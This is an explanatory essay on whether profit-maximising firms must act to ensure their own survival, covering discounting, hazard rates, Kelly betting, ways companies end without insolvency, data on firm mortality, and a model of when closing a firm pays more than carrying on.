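# Whether profit-maximising agents must act to ensure their own survival

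## What the question asks, and three meanings of maximising money

Economists usually model a firm as an agent whose only aim is to make as much money as possible for its owners. That aim does not include the firm's survival. But a closed firm sells nothing, and a gambler with no money left cannot place another bet, so it seems that anyone who wants to make the most money over the long run must also act to ensure their own survival.

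Related ideas appear in two literatures. The economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued in the early 1950s that competition eliminates firms that make no profit, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay in existence. Economic theorists nonetheless paid survival little attention for a long time. In *Survival under Production Uncertainty*, Majumdar and Radner (1992) placed their subject well outside the mainstream of economics, which they said puts "achieving the best" ahead of "averting failure". Radner wrote in *Economic Survival* (1995) that textbooks give firms the goal of maximising profit or value, and that general equilibrium theory, the study of how all the markets in an economy settle together, had hardly accounted for the failure of firms.

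### Three claims in one inference

The "must" in the inference can express claims of very different strength. On the weak claim, a profit-maximiser has a reason to keep existing whenever doing so adds to its profit. This reason is instrumental, meaning that survival matters only as a means to something else, and it lapses once continuing to exist adds no profit. On the strong claim, maximising profit makes an agent take every available action that raises its chance of survival. The outcome claim is a prediction that profit-maximisers are the agents that last, whatever their motives.

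Suppose a café on an eroding sea front pays its owner £20,000 a year, and nobody would buy the site. Closing would lose that income, so the weak claim holds. The strong claim fails if a sea wall would cost £200,000 and add only £50,000 to the owner's expected income, because a profit-maximising owner would then accept the danger and not build it. The outcome claim fails if the café next door belongs to an enthusiast who builds a wall, takes no money out, and stays open after a storm destroys the first café.

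The gap between profit and survival also appears in cases other than sea walls. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, modelled a firm whose earnings fluctuate at random, and worked out which policy gives it the best chance of never failing. That policy never pays the owners anything, so nobody who ran the firm for money would choose it. The same gap exists in the laboratory study *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, where subjects drew earnings from a fluctuating cash reserve and the policy with the highest expected earnings did not always have the best odds of survival.

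The original inference needs something close to the strong claim, although few economists would assert that claim explicitly and it may look like a straw man. A reason that a £200,000 bill can outweigh is still a reason, but it does not support the word "must".

### Later money, and the chance of not being there to collect it

A pound today is worth more than a pound due in ten years, if only because its holder can invest it in the meantime. The discount rate, written r, is the yearly rate at which someone marks down future money against money today. The present value of a future sum is its value after this markdown, calculated by dividing the sum by (1 + r) once for each year of waiting. British civil servants who follow HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) use 3.5% a year for the first thirty years of a project. At that rate, £1,000 due in ten years has a present value of £1,000 ÷ 1.035¹⁰,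 or about £709.

That is a government's rate, for weighing costs and benefits to society. A firm's rate is closer to what investors could earn by putting their money elsewhere. *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* contrasts this approach with the Treasury's. At an illustrative rate of 10%, the same £1,000 is worth £386 today, or £57 if the wait is thirty years. An owner who discounts at 10% therefore has fairly little to gain from the firm still existing in thirty years, unless its payouts have grown a great deal by then.

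The hazard rate, written λ, is the chance per year that an existing agent ceases to exist. Suppose the firm receives the £1,000 only if it still exists in ten years, and the hazard rate is 2% a year. Its chance of lasting that long is 0.98¹⁰, about 82%, which reduces the expected present value from £709 to £579. The hazard therefore lowers present value much as a higher discount rate would. The Treasury's 3.5% discount rate includes a similar allowance, with 1.0 percentage point for catastrophic risk, such as a natural disaster unconnected with the project. Another 0.5 points reflect impatience, and the remaining 2.0 reflect the expectation that people will be richer later and value an extra pound less.

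An agent with a steady 2% risk of ceasing to exist each year survives for fifty years on average and has less than a 2% chance of reaching two hundred. Any agent whose yearly risk stays above some fixed level, however low, will eventually cease to exist. In the outcome claim, "last" should therefore mean "last longer than the others", at least for agents whose yearly risk does not fall towards zero as they age.

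Averages like the £579 matter most to someone who is risk-neutral, meaning they rank gambles only by average payoff. Offered either £1 million for certain or a 51% chance of £2 million, a risk-neutral person takes the gamble, because its average payoff is £1.02 million. Most people would take the certain £1 million. Their caution is usually described with expected utility theory. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) explains that in this theory people maximise the average of some function of money, so they may prefer one gamble to another with the same average payoff. Dutta and Radner define profit in a risk-neutral way, and quote Friedman's remark that ranking prospects by expected receipts perhaps suits firms better than individuals. A risk-neutral owner counts the payouts lost if the firm fails, but adds no further penalty for the failure itself.

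Insolvency means being unable to pay debts when due, or owing more than one owns. British law uses both tests. Under section 123 of the *Insolvency Act 1986*, a company counts as unable to pay its debts if a court is satisfied that it cannot pay them as they fall due, or that its assets are worth less than its liabilities, including debts that may or will arise later. A company also counts as unable to pay if it neglects a creditor's formal written demand for more than £750 for three weeks. Under American federal debt-collection law, in the U.S. Code (2023), a debtor is insolvent if its debts exceed its assets, and is presumed insolvent if it is generally not paying its debts. A company can fail one test and pass the other. For example, a builder with £2 million of unsold land, £1 million of debt and no cash for this month's bills cannot pay its debts when due, but owns more than it owes.

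Mathematical models replace all this with a simpler rule. In Dutta and Radner's model, the firm fails the first time its capital reaches zero, with no creditor or court involved. They suggest informally that this rule can be read as a consequence of how costly it is to raise new money. In such models, this moment is called ruin. Ruin is only a rough proxy for insolvency and a rougher one for ceasing to exist, since administrators sometimes rescue insolvent companies and owners often close solvent ones.

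### What "the most money over the long run" can mean

People use "maximising money over the long run" to mean maximising at least three different quantities, and whether an agent must act to ensure its own survival depends on which one is meant.

The usual candidate in the theory of the firm is the expected present value of the money paid out to owners. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, note in passing that "present value" is the more accurate name for what economists loosely call profit. In yearly steps, Dutta and Radner's version of the measure is:

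V = E[ D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + … + D_T/(1 + r)^T ]

Here D₁, D₂ and so on are the payouts in each year, T is the year the firm fails (if it ever does), and E is the average over all possible outcomes. In the three claims above, "profit" means V. Survival affects V only through T, when the payouts stop.

Dutta and Radner considered counting earnings instead of payouts. Taking money out of the firm shortens its expected life and does nothing for its earnings, so an owner who wanted the largest present value of earnings would leave all the money inside, and investors would never see a return. Dutta and Radner reasonably found that conclusion unacceptable and rejected the idea. The choice of measure matters for the strong claim, because a firm maximising earnings would hoard cash much as a pure survivor would, whereas a firm maximising payouts can hold money back for safety only by paying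 its owners less. With payouts as the measure, Dutta and Radner's profit-maximising firm is certain to fail eventually.

Maximising money can also mean maximising expected wealth at some far date, with no payouts along the way. This measure suits a fund that will pay out everything in fifty years. Expected wealth is an average over all possible outcomes, so a small chance of an enormous fortune can outweigh a large chance of nothing. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler who receives baseball results over a private but unreliable wire and can bet at even odds before the public hears them. If the wire is right more often than wrong, betting everything on every game gives the highest expected wealth, but a gambler who does this indefinitely is certain to go broke.

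Kelly preferred to look at the long-run growth rate of wealth. With V₀ the starting capital and V_N the capital after N bets, he defined it as

G = the limit, as N grows without end, of (1/N) × log₂(V_N/V₀)

so that G = 1 means a doubling with every bet. The difference from expected wealth shows up in a small case. Suppose an investment has equal chances of rising by 50% and falling by 40% each year. Its average yearly change is a gain of 5%, so expected wealth climbs for ever. But £100 that goes through one good year and one bad one, in either order, ends as £90, and over a long run good and bad years come in about equal numbers. The growth rate is negative. As for survival, an investor who cares about growth never stakes everything on a bet that might lose, because no later gain can multiply a capital of zero. That does not make the investor timid: Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal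 Betting*, describe the strategy that maximises growth as rather aggressive.

Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, give a reason to prefer one measure to another. They argue that an expected value has meaning only where there are many parallel cases to average over, or where the average for one case over time equals the average across many cases. An investor with small stakes in a thousand unconnected ventures gets close to the average return. But a single venture has only one history, and if it goes broke in the third year, it can't draw on the money it would have made with better luck.

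However, growth is not always the right measure, and Kelly did not claim it was. He pointed out that if the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but forbade him to reinvest his winnings, he should maximise the expected value of each bet. The case for maximising the growth rate rests on compounding. A firm that reinvests some of its earnings and pays out the rest falls between these two cases. The economist Paul Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, disputed the belief that over a long enough run of bets, maximising growth is the best policy, or nearly the best, whatever utility a person attaches to final wealth. According to Hakobyan and Lototsky, under fairly general conditions maximising growth amounts to maximising the average logarithm of final wealth, which reflects one attitude to risk among many and differs from risk neutrality.

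### Whose survival

Kelly's gambler places the bets, gets the money and can go broke, though he is still alive when his money is gone. A company divides these roles. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, registration creates a legal person distinct from its members, who own it, and from its directors, who manage it. "Its own survival" therefore means something different for each party.

The company survives as long as it remains a legal person, whoever owns or runs it. For the owners, what has to survive is the value of their stake, which can outlive the company. If a chain buys the café's business for a good price and the owners then dissolve the company, they are better off even though the company no longer exists. Conversely, when lenders to a failing company take its shares in place of the debts it owes them, the company continues but the old owners may be left with nothing. For managers, survival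 means keeping their jobs. Dutta and Radner mention takeover, by another firm or by the company's own shareholders, as a further way in which an entrepreneur can "fail", but a firm can be financially healthy after a takeover, with someone else running it.

Jensen and Meckling would object to the phrase "the firm's own survival". In their account, a firm is a legal fiction that lets the law treat an organisation as an individual, and through which owners, managers, workers, lenders and customers contract with one another. Its behaviour results from all these parties pursuing their own ends, as a price results from trading in the wheat market, and people rarely attribute motives to the wheat market. This raises a difficulty even for readers who don't accept the whole theory. If profit is money paid to owners, then the reason in the weak claim belongs to the owners. The managers are in a position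 to act on it, but Jensen and Meckling stress that they will not always act in the owners' best interests, and their actions preserve or end a third thing, the company.

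## How firms and other organisations end without going insolvent

Companies often end with money in the bank and all their bills paid, whereas in Dutta and Radner's model a firm ends only when it runs out of capital. If real firms ended only that way, each extra pound in reserve would make a firm safer, and a firm that sought money would come close to protecting its own existence. In practice, the owners sometimes decide to end a solvent company, and sometimes a registrar, a court or a parliament does. The business may continue after the company is gone, and a company may also outlast its business.

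### Endings that owners choose

Large companies most often end by merger. The directors of both companies agree terms, and the shareholders usually then vote on them. Under section 259 of the Delaware Code (2025), the law that covers most large American companies, a company that merges into another loses its separate existence. Its property and debts pass to the surviving company, and creditors can pursue that company as if it had borrowed the money itself. Credit Suisse AG ended this way on 31 May 2024, when it left Zurich's commercial register and UBS AG took over all its rights and obligations (UBS, 2024). UBS had bought the bank's parent group a year earlier, in an emergency sale while customers were withdrawing their money, so a merger can also absorb a firm that might otherwise have failed.

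An acquisition need not end the company. If the buyer only purchases the shares, the company continues as a subsidiary. Twitter, Inc. still existed after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, but it later merged into X Corp. and "no longer exists", according to an April 2023 court filing quoted in Silicon UK's *Twitter No Longer Exists, As X Corp Takes Over* (2023). X Corp. replaced it as defendant in the lawsuit, and the website kept running.

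Owners can also end a company that has no successor. In Britain, the directors of a company that has stopped trading can ask Companies House, the government registry, to strike it off the register. According to *54. Dissolved companies*, the official guidance for those who handle liquidations in public office, the company must not have traded or changed its name in the previous three months, and it must not be in insolvency proceedings. The directors must send a copy of the application to every shareholder, creditor and employee within seven days. The registrar then advertises the application and removes the company unless someone shows good reason not to. Directors may apply, for example, because they want to retire and nobody will take over, because a group no longer needs a subsidiary's name, or because the idea behind the company proved unworkable (Companies House, 2024).

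Shareholders of Third Harmonic Bio, an American drug developer, also chose to dissolve their company, with far more money at stake. According to RTTNews' *Third Harmonic Bio To Dissolve* (2025), 99.9% of the votes cast in June 2025 were in favour. The company expected to pay out at least $5.30 a share that autumn or slightly before, and up to $5.44 in all. It was also looking for a buyer for its experimental drug, so the drug could outlast the company.

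Anything a British company still owns when it dissolves passes to the Crown, according to the government's *Claiming money or property from a dissolved company*. A company with much to distribute therefore usually goes through a solvent liquidation first, known as a members' voluntary liquidation. A company can do this if its directors believe it can pay all its debts within twelve months. A liquidator sells the assets, pays the creditors and gives the rest to the shareholders.

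A large American example is Altaba, the former Yahoo! Inc., which was left with investments, chiefly in the Chinese company Alibaba, after it sold the Yahoo websites to Verizon in 2017. According to Altaba's *Office Update*, the board and stockholders approved a liquidation in 2019, and its *Plan of Complete Liquidation and Dissolution* gives 4 October that year as the date of its legal dissolution. In October 2020 Altaba announced a distribution of $4.3 billion (Altaba, 2020), and it later announced another of $103.9 million for May 2025, more than five years after the dissolution (Altaba, 2025).

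A company can keep making payments after it is dissolved because legal dissolution is less final than ruin in a mathematical model. Under section 278 of the Delaware Code, a dissolved corporation continues for at least three years to settle its affairs, and under section 311 it can revoke a voluntary dissolution during that time. A British company that is restored to the register is treated as if it had never been dissolved.

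Founders can also set an end date. Under section 84 of the Insolvency Act 1986, shareholders may wind up a company when the period fixed in its articles runs out or an event named in them occurs, but they must still pass a resolution. A charter from a legislature can leave the owners less choice. In 1791 Congress chartered the first Bank of the United States for twenty years, and the bank closed in 1811, solvent and profitable, after Congress narrowly refused to renew the charter.

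### Endings that others impose

Companies House can strike a company off without an application if the registrar has reason to believe it is no longer in business. Typical evidence is that the company has no directors, or has not filed its accounts or its confirmation statement, a yearly check of its registered details. The process takes about six months and includes two letters and a public notice. This gives a company that is still trading time to respond, and creditors can ask the registrar to wait while they pursue a debt.

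Courts mostly wind up companies that cannot pay their debts, but they can also do so for other reasons. In July 2025 the High Court in Manchester wound up five companies that had filed false accounts, one of which claimed a turnover of £642 million. Investigators found no sign of genuine business at any of them, according to the Insolvency Service's *Five companies shut down for filing false and forged accounts*. The Official Receiver, a public official, became their liquidator.

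A company that loses its licence still exists but can no longer run the business that depended on it. Thames Television, which broadcast to London on weekdays, lost its licence to a higher bidder, Carlton, in a 1991 auction. It stopped broadcasting at the end of 1992 but continued to make programmes.

Nationalisation changes a company's owners, but the company and its business continue. When Parliament nationalised the Bank of England in 1946, the Treasury took all of its stock and gave the former holders government stock in exchange. Shareholders in Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that the British government nationalised in 2008 after a run by depositors, received nothing.

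A break-up divides a business among several companies, which may include the original one. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order to split up Standard Oil for monopolising the oil trade. The parent company, Standard Oil of New Jersey, had to hand its shares in more than thirty subsidiaries to its shareholders, who then owned the same businesses as separate companies. The parent survived and is now ExxonMobil.

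### What the British register records

Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK* (2026) shows how common some of these endings are. Between April and June 2026 the registrar dissolved 156,515 companies, out of about 5.5 million on the register. Of these, 80,643 had applied to be dissolved, 67,815 went through compulsory strike-off, and 8,057, about 5% of the total, went through liquidation. The total was unusually low because an outage of online services in June held up strike-offs. In the previous quarter the registrar dissolved 190,836 companies, according to Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK, January to March 2026* (2026).

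About a third of company liquidations in the year to March 2025 were solvent. Companies House's *Companies register activities April 2024 to March 2025* (2025) lists 12,579 solvent liquidations and 24,229 insolvent ones.

The same release gives 726,735 dissolutions for the year, or roughly 13% of the companies on the register. The Insolvency Service's *Company insolvencies, June 2026* (2026) reports that one company in 198 in England and Wales, or about 0.5%, entered formal insolvency in the year to June 2026. Even in the recession of 2008–09, the rate peaked at only 1.1%. The comparison is rough because the years and territories differ, but a British company appears to be more than twenty times as likely to be dissolved in a given year as to enter formal insolvency.

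From April to June 2026, 147,982 companies left the register in England and Wales, and 5,779 became insolvent. The insolvency total is the sum of April's 2,085 cases, from the Insolvency Service's *Company insolvencies, April 2026* (2026), and those for May and June. The two groups are mostly different companies, because an insolvent company can take a long time to be dissolved.

The figure of some 150,000 in three months overstates how many healthy businesses closed. Companies stay on the register whether or not they trade, and many of those that left it were dormant, although the quarterly figures do not count these separately. The average company that closed in the year to March 2025 was only 4.5 years old. A company must have stopped trading before it can apply for strike-off, so a voluntary dissolution usually removes it from the register some time after its business has ended. The statistics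 do not record why the business ended.

Strike-off can also hide insolvency. Directors of a company that cannot pay its debts may stop filing and let the registrar strike it off, which avoids the cost of a liquidation. According to HMRC's *Debt Management and Banking Manual*, HMRC can take no further action to recover a debt while a company remains dissolved. Creditors can object before the strike-off or ask a court afterwards to restore the company. Officials may also investigate directors who repeatedly abandon companies with unpaid debts, as *Dissolved company investigations* explains. The insolvency figures therefore understate how many companies cannot pay their debts, but the register does not show how many of the 67,815 compulsory strike-offs left creditors unpaid.

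### How long listed companies last

Listed companies are far fewer and much better documented. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) covers 26,561 companies listed in North America between 1950 and 2009, using Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts. It dates a company's birth to the year it first reported sales in the database, and its death to the year it stopped. A company founded in 1900 and listed in 1960 therefore counts as born in 1960, and a company that leaves the stock exchange for private ownership counts as dead even if its business does not change.

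Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether firms become safer as they age. Some argued that young firms are the most at risk because they lack experience and established relationships. Others thought that new firms survive for a while on their starting capital and become vulnerable when it runs out, or that old firms accumulate rules and fall behind as conditions change.

Daepp and colleagues could not know the full lifespans of companies that were still alive in 2009. When they used only companies that had both appeared and disappeared within the study period, they found a half-life of about seven years, meaning that half of any group had disappeared within that time. This estimate is too low because it leaves out the companies that lasted longest.

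They therefore turned to methods that include the survivors. One of these, the Kaplan–Meier method, takes each age in turn and asks what fraction of the companies observed at that age disappeared within the year. If N₁ companies are under observation in their first year and D₁ of them disappear, N₂ and D₂ are the same numbers for the second year, and so on, the chance of lasting t years is:

S(t) = (1 − D₁/N₁) × (1 − D₂/N₂) × … × (1 − D_t/N_t)

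A company still alive in 2009 counts in N for every age at which it was observed, but never in D. This method gave a half-life of 10.5 years. A simpler calculation assumes the same hazard rate at every age and divides the number of deaths by the companies' combined years of life. It gave λ = 0.058, or 5.8% a year, and a half-life of about twelve years.

A constant hazard rate fitted the data fairly well. A company that had been listed for thirty years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one that had been listed for ten, and the pattern held across business sectors. But fewer companies disappeared in their first few years than a constant rate would imply, and companies larger at entry to the database tended to last longer. The database also contains almost no deaths before 1975, probably because it left out many companies that had failed. Daepp and colleagues repeated the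 analysis on later years alone, and the half-lives changed by less than two years.

Their extrapolation to very old companies is weaker. They calculated that at a hazard rate of 0.1, about 4,500 out of 100 million companies would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. They noted that this may conflict with the existence of centuries-old firms in Japan and Europe. But 0.1 is close to the estimate that left out the survivors. At 0.058, around 900 of the 100 million would reach 200. The fitted curves also suggested that more companies may be extremely long-lived than any constant rate allows.

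Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of the deaths, bankruptcy for 4.5%, liquidation for 3.5% and going private for 2.8%. However, the database lists 28.0% of the deaths under "other" and 15.2% under "unlisted", so more than two-fifths have no informative cause. Depending on how those companies ended, financial failure could account for anywhere from 8% to about half of all the deaths.

Later work on American stock exchanges suggests the true share is well above the bottom of that range. Eckbo and Lithell (2023), in *Merger-Driven Listing Dynamics*, counted 18,919 departures from the three main US exchanges between 1980 and 2020. Acquisitions accounted for 10,063 of them, or 53%. Another 7,063, or 37%, were delistings "for cause", which happen when a company files for bankruptcy, its share price falls below a set minimum, or it breaks some other listing requirement. Many of the companies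 whose deaths are unexplained in Compustat were therefore probably in trouble. But a company can lose its listing for cause and stay in business for years.

Mergers are also the main reason for delisting in more recent figures from other countries. Liu (2025), in *Global delisting trends*, found that mergers and acquisitions accounted for more than 60% of delistings on 69 exchanges from 2010 to 2024. Voluntary departures were generally below 10% a year, apart from a wave of companies going private in 2016. Involuntary delistings rise when the economy is under stress, and reached about 30% in 2023, after interest rates had risen. *The listing gap*, by the economist René Stulz, reports that the number of listed companies in the United States fell from 8,025 in 1996 to 4,315 in 2023. He attributes the fall to a shortage of new listings and a high rate of departures, to which mergers contributed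 most.

### Whether an acquired firm has died

If acquisition counts as death, it is the leading cause of death among listed companies. A company legally ceases to exist when it merges into another, but not when it becomes a subsidiary. Its legal status does not settle what happened to the business, however. Daepp and colleagues counted acquisitions as deaths, but noted that acquired companies often persist in some form inside other organisations.

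Eckbo and Lithell made the opposite choice, treating a listed company as a bundle of the original firm and everything it had bought since 1980. When one listed company buys another, their count of firms stays the same. When a listed company buys a private one large enough to have been listed, the count rises by one. If the buyer later leaves the exchange for any reason other than being bought by another listed company, they subtract it and all its past purchases.

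American exchanges had 3,633 listed companies in 2020, about half as many as in 1996. Adding the 8,562 firms that those companies had absorbed brings the total to 12,195, only 84 fewer than the 1996 figure adjusted in the same way. Eckbo and Lithell conclude that the "missing" American companies in effect still exist inside their buyers.

That conclusion needs care in a study of survival, because it follows from the counting rule. Eckbo and Lithell did not check whether each of the 8,562 firms was still operating. If a buyer closed a firm's factories and dismissed its staff within a year, the firm would still be in the total for as long as the buyer stayed listed. The rule suits their question of how well stock markets keep firms under public ownership, because the buyer's investors own whatever became of the firm it bought. The total is much weaker evidence of whether the acquired businesses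 lasted.

Acquisition is best treated as the end of a profit-maximising firm as a separate decision-maker, even when its business carries on. The sale price is in effect a final payout to the former owners, and the buyer now decides what the business does. Managers may resist such a sale because they could lose their jobs.

Whether acquisition counts as death also affects the outcome claim, that profit-maximisers are the agents that last. A profitable firm may attract a buyer early, and if acquisition counts as death, its success has shortened its life. If the firm is instead taken to survive acquisition, it lasts as long as the buyer does, and perhaps longer if another company then takes over the buyer.

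### Organisations without owners

Government agencies, charities and foundations have no owners who would receive money from selling or closing them. If many companies end because their owners expect such payments, these bodies should last longer than companies.

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman gave some support to this in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He listed 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923 and found that 148 still existed in 1973. That is a hazard rate of about 0.3% a year, compared with the 5.8% that Daepp and colleagues estimated for listed companies. However, Kaufman defined survival generously, counting an agency as the same even if its duties or parent department changed, provided it remained a recognisable unit.

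Later researchers objected that Kaufman compared lists from only two dates, so he missed agencies that opened and closed in between. The New Deal and the Second World War produced many such agencies. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis followed federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62% of them had ended. Agencies were most at risk when their political opponents came to power. Lewis's figure is hard to compare with Kaufman's because they studied different sets of agencies and distinguished termination from reorganisation differently, but it undermines the idea that government agencies hardly ever end.

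Some foundations plan their own end. Atlantic Philanthropies, which Charles Feeney set up with his fortune from duty-free shops, gave away about $8 billion and closed in 2020. The Gates Foundation announced in 2025 that it would spend virtually all of its money and close at the end of 2045. A foundation that spent only its investment returns might continue indefinitely, but Feeney and Gates preferred to do more good sooner, even though this meant their foundations would close.

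Other organisations must decide whether to continue when they achieve their aim. Freedom to Marry, which campaigned for same-sex marriage in the United States, shut itself down within a year of the 2015 Supreme Court ruling that legalised it nationwide. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, known for its March of Dimes appeals, faced the same decision after vaccines brought polio under control in the 1950s. In 1958 it took up the prevention of birth defects instead, and it still exists. Its leaders may have made the change because they thought an organisation with so many volunteers and donors was too useful to waste, or because they wanted to keep it going for its own sake.

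### Which endings more money would have prevented

A larger cash reserve would have kept many insolvent companies going for longer. It would probably also have prevented some endings that were not recorded as insolvencies, such as the emergency sale of Credit Suisse, the nationalisation of Northern Rock, and strike-offs where the directors had stopped filing because they could not pay. Thames Television might have kept its licence if it had bid more. But in the same auction TVS, which held the licence for the south of England, made the highest bid in its region and was rejected because the regulator doubted that it could keep up the payments.

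Altaba had billions of dollars and closed in order to distribute them to its shareholders, so a larger reserve would only have increased the distribution. Better prospects might have helped Third Harmonic survive more than cash, because its shareholders could have voted to carry on if they had expected the drug to earn them more than a sale would. Similarly, a director who wants to retire will find a successor more easily if the firm makes a good profit.

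In other cases, survival had little to do with money. The Bank of the United States needed a few more votes in Congress, and a solvent company facing strike-off over missing accounts needs to file them. For Standard Oil, making money was part of the danger, because its profits came from the dominance that led the government to sue.

The American delisting figures roughly indicate how often extra money would have helped companies survive. It would most often have helped the 37% that left the exchanges for cause, and less often the 53% that were acquired, though some of those sold themselves because they were in difficulty. A similar estimate for Britain would require knowing how many struck-off companies had unpaid debts. In both countries, though, many companies ended because their owners agreed to it, so a company run purely to survive would need protection from its owners as well as enough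 money to pay its debts.

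## What survival is worth to a profit-maximiser, and when closing pays more

Altaba's shareholders received billions of dollars because their company closed. Closing a firm pays when its owners would get more by ending it now than they could expect if it carried on. If carrying on is worth more, a profit-maximising firm will spend no more than the difference on survival.

### The value of a firm that could end at any time

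Suppose a firm pays its owners a steady π a year and faces a constant hazard rate λ. When it ends, for whatever reason, the owners receive its liquidation value, L. They discount future money at r, the return they could earn by investing elsewhere.

Let V be what the firm is worth to its owners while it carries on. If they could sell it for V and invest the money, they would earn rV a year, so V must be the amount at which keeping the firm brings in exactly as much. Keeping it brings in π. It also exposes the owners to a yearly chance λ of losing something worth V and receiving L in its place, which changes their wealth by λ(L − V) a year on average. Therefore:

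rV = π + λ(L − V)

Solving for V gives:

V = (π + λL)/(r + λ)

If the owners receive nothing at the end, this shrinks to π/(r + λ), and the hazard rate simply adds to the discount rate.

Now suppose the firm can lower its hazard rate by Δλ if it spends c a year, perhaps on sprinklers or a second supplier. Its payouts fall to π − c and its hazard rate to λ − Δλ. Putting these into the formula shows that the owners are exactly as well off as before when:

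c = (V − L) × Δλ

The firm will spend at most Δλ(V − L) a year on survival. The spending lowers the owners' yearly chance of losing V − L by Δλ, and risk-neutral owners will pay no more than the expected loss avoided.

The limit is above zero only if V is greater than L. Subtracting L from the formula for V gives:

V − L = (π − rL)/(r + λ)

The denominator of the fraction is always positive, so its sign depends on whether π is greater than rL, the yearly interest the owners could earn on the liquidation value. The owners want the firm to survive if it pays them more than that interest, and should close it if it pays them less.

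A firm can make a profit in the everyday sense and still fail this test. Suppose a shop earns £30,000 a year in premises worth £1 million. Its owners could earn £50,000 a year by closing it, selling the premises and investing the money at 5%, so they no longer have the reason to keep it going that the weak claim describes. Owners whose firm passes the test do have that reason, but it justifies spending only a limited amount on survival, and the strong claim allows for no such limit.

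### A worked example

Let π be 10 and λ be 5%. The table gives the value of the firm as a going concern, and the most it would pay each year to lower its hazard rate by one percentage point, for owners who discount at 5% and at 20%.

| Liquidation value (L) | V at r = 5% | Most it would pay a year | V at r = 20% | Most it would pay a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 40 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 125 | 0.75 | 50 | 0 |
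| 150 | 175 | 0.25 | 70 | Closing pays more |
| 250 | 225 | Closing pays more | 90 | Closing pays more |

The owners who discount at 5% and have nothing to sell would give up 1 a year, a tenth of their income from the firm, to cut the hazard rate from 5% to 4%, which would raise the firm's expected life from 20 years to 25. If the same improvement cost 1.5 a year, they would refuse it, because the firm's value would fall from 100 to about 94 even though its expected life would still rise.

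With a liquidation value of 150, the limit falls to 0.25, because the owners would lose only 25 if the firm ended. With a liquidation value of 250, they gain 25 by closing at once.

Impatience weakens the incentive a good deal. At a discount rate of 20%, owners whose assets have no resale value would pay only 0.4 a year for the same improvement. If they could sell the assets for 150, they would close a firm that more patient owners would keep, because 150 invested at 20% earns 30 a year and the firm pays them only 10.

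If the firm has nothing to sell, its owners would pay at most a fraction λ/(r + λ) of its payouts to remove the danger altogether. With a hazard rate of 5%, that is half at a discount rate of 5% and a fifth at 20%. The fraction approaches one as the discount rate approaches zero, so extremely patient owners would spend almost everything the firm earned on removing the danger. This is about as close as the model comes to the strong claim, but it requires that the firm can buy complete safety. Even owners who did not discount the future at all would pay no more than 2 a year to lower the hazard rate from 5% to 4%.

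### When a failure pays less than a closure

So far the owners receive the same amount however the firm ends. Usually they get more from an orderly sale than from a fire or a run on a bank. Let F be what they receive if the firm fails, and keep L for what they receive if they close it now. The value of carrying on becomes (π + λF)/(r + λ), and closing pays more when:

π < rL + λ(L − F)

The new last term is the average yearly loss from leaving the owners' money exposed to a failure. In the example with a liquidation value of 150 and a discount rate of 5%, the firm had to earn more than 7.5 a year to be worth keeping. If a failure would leave the owners with nothing, that threshold rises to 15. The firm earns 10, so they should liquidate it before it fails. A threat to a firm's existence can therefore lead a profit-maximising owner to close it sooner.

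The chance to sell also reduces what owners will spend on safety. Suppose they could cut the hazard rate from 5% to 1%. Without a buyer, they would pay up to 4 a year for this. With a buyer offering 150, they would pay at most 1 a year, and would sell if the cut cost more.

The café on the eroding sea front had no buyer, and its figures fit an owner who discounts at 10% and faces a one-in-thirty chance each year that a storm will destroy it. That owner would pay up to £5,000 a year to remove the danger, but the sea wall costs £200,000, which could earn £20,000 a year elsewhere. Insurance would reduce the amount the owner would pay. If a policy paid out £100,000 after a storm, the limit would be £2,500 a year, leaving aside the premium.

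Failure can also cost owners more than they put in, which makes F negative. Shareholders in Californian state banks in the 1890s had unlimited liability, so a failed bank's creditors could pursue the shareholders' personal wealth. *Choosing To Fail*, a study of these banks during and after the financial panic of 1893, linked their presidents to census records and measured how much each stood to lose. The usual indicators of a bank's condition predicted which banks were liquidated involuntarily but did not explain which closed by choice. Voluntary closures depended on the presidents' exposure to liability, their personal wealth and local economic risks. This is roughly what the extra term in the exit rule predicts, although presidents with more at stake may also have differed in other ways.

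### Running at a loss while waiting for better prices

Earnings rise and fall, so an owner who closes a loss-making firm gives up the chance of a recovery. Assuming steady earnings makes the decision to close too easy, because a firm that is not worth keeping today would never be worth keeping later.

A hypothetical quarry will lose £20,000 this year. A year from now, the price of stone will settle permanently at one of two equally likely levels. The quarry would earn £5,000 a year at the higher price and lose £15,000 a year at the lower one. On average, it would lose money every year, so an owner who had to decide today whether to run it for ever would close it.

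But the owner can run the quarry for one year and then decide. If the price is high, the quarry will be worth £100,000 at a discount rate of 5%. If the price is low, the owner closes it and loses nothing more. An even chance of £100,000 in a year's time is worth about £47,600 today. Subtracting this year's loss of £20,000 makes running the quarry for the year worth about £27,600, compared with nothing for closing now.

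Waiting pays here because closure is hard to reverse. If the owner could close the quarry now and reopen it next year at little cost, they would have no reason to run it at a loss in the meantime. In this example, closing now is better if reopening would cost less than £42,000.

Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, worked out the general case, in which the price of a firm's product moves randomly and the firm can enter or leave the market at any time. An active firm has an option to leave and an idle firm has an option to enter, and using either option replaces it with the other. In the solution, the firm enters when the price rises above one threshold and leaves when it falls below a second, lower threshold.

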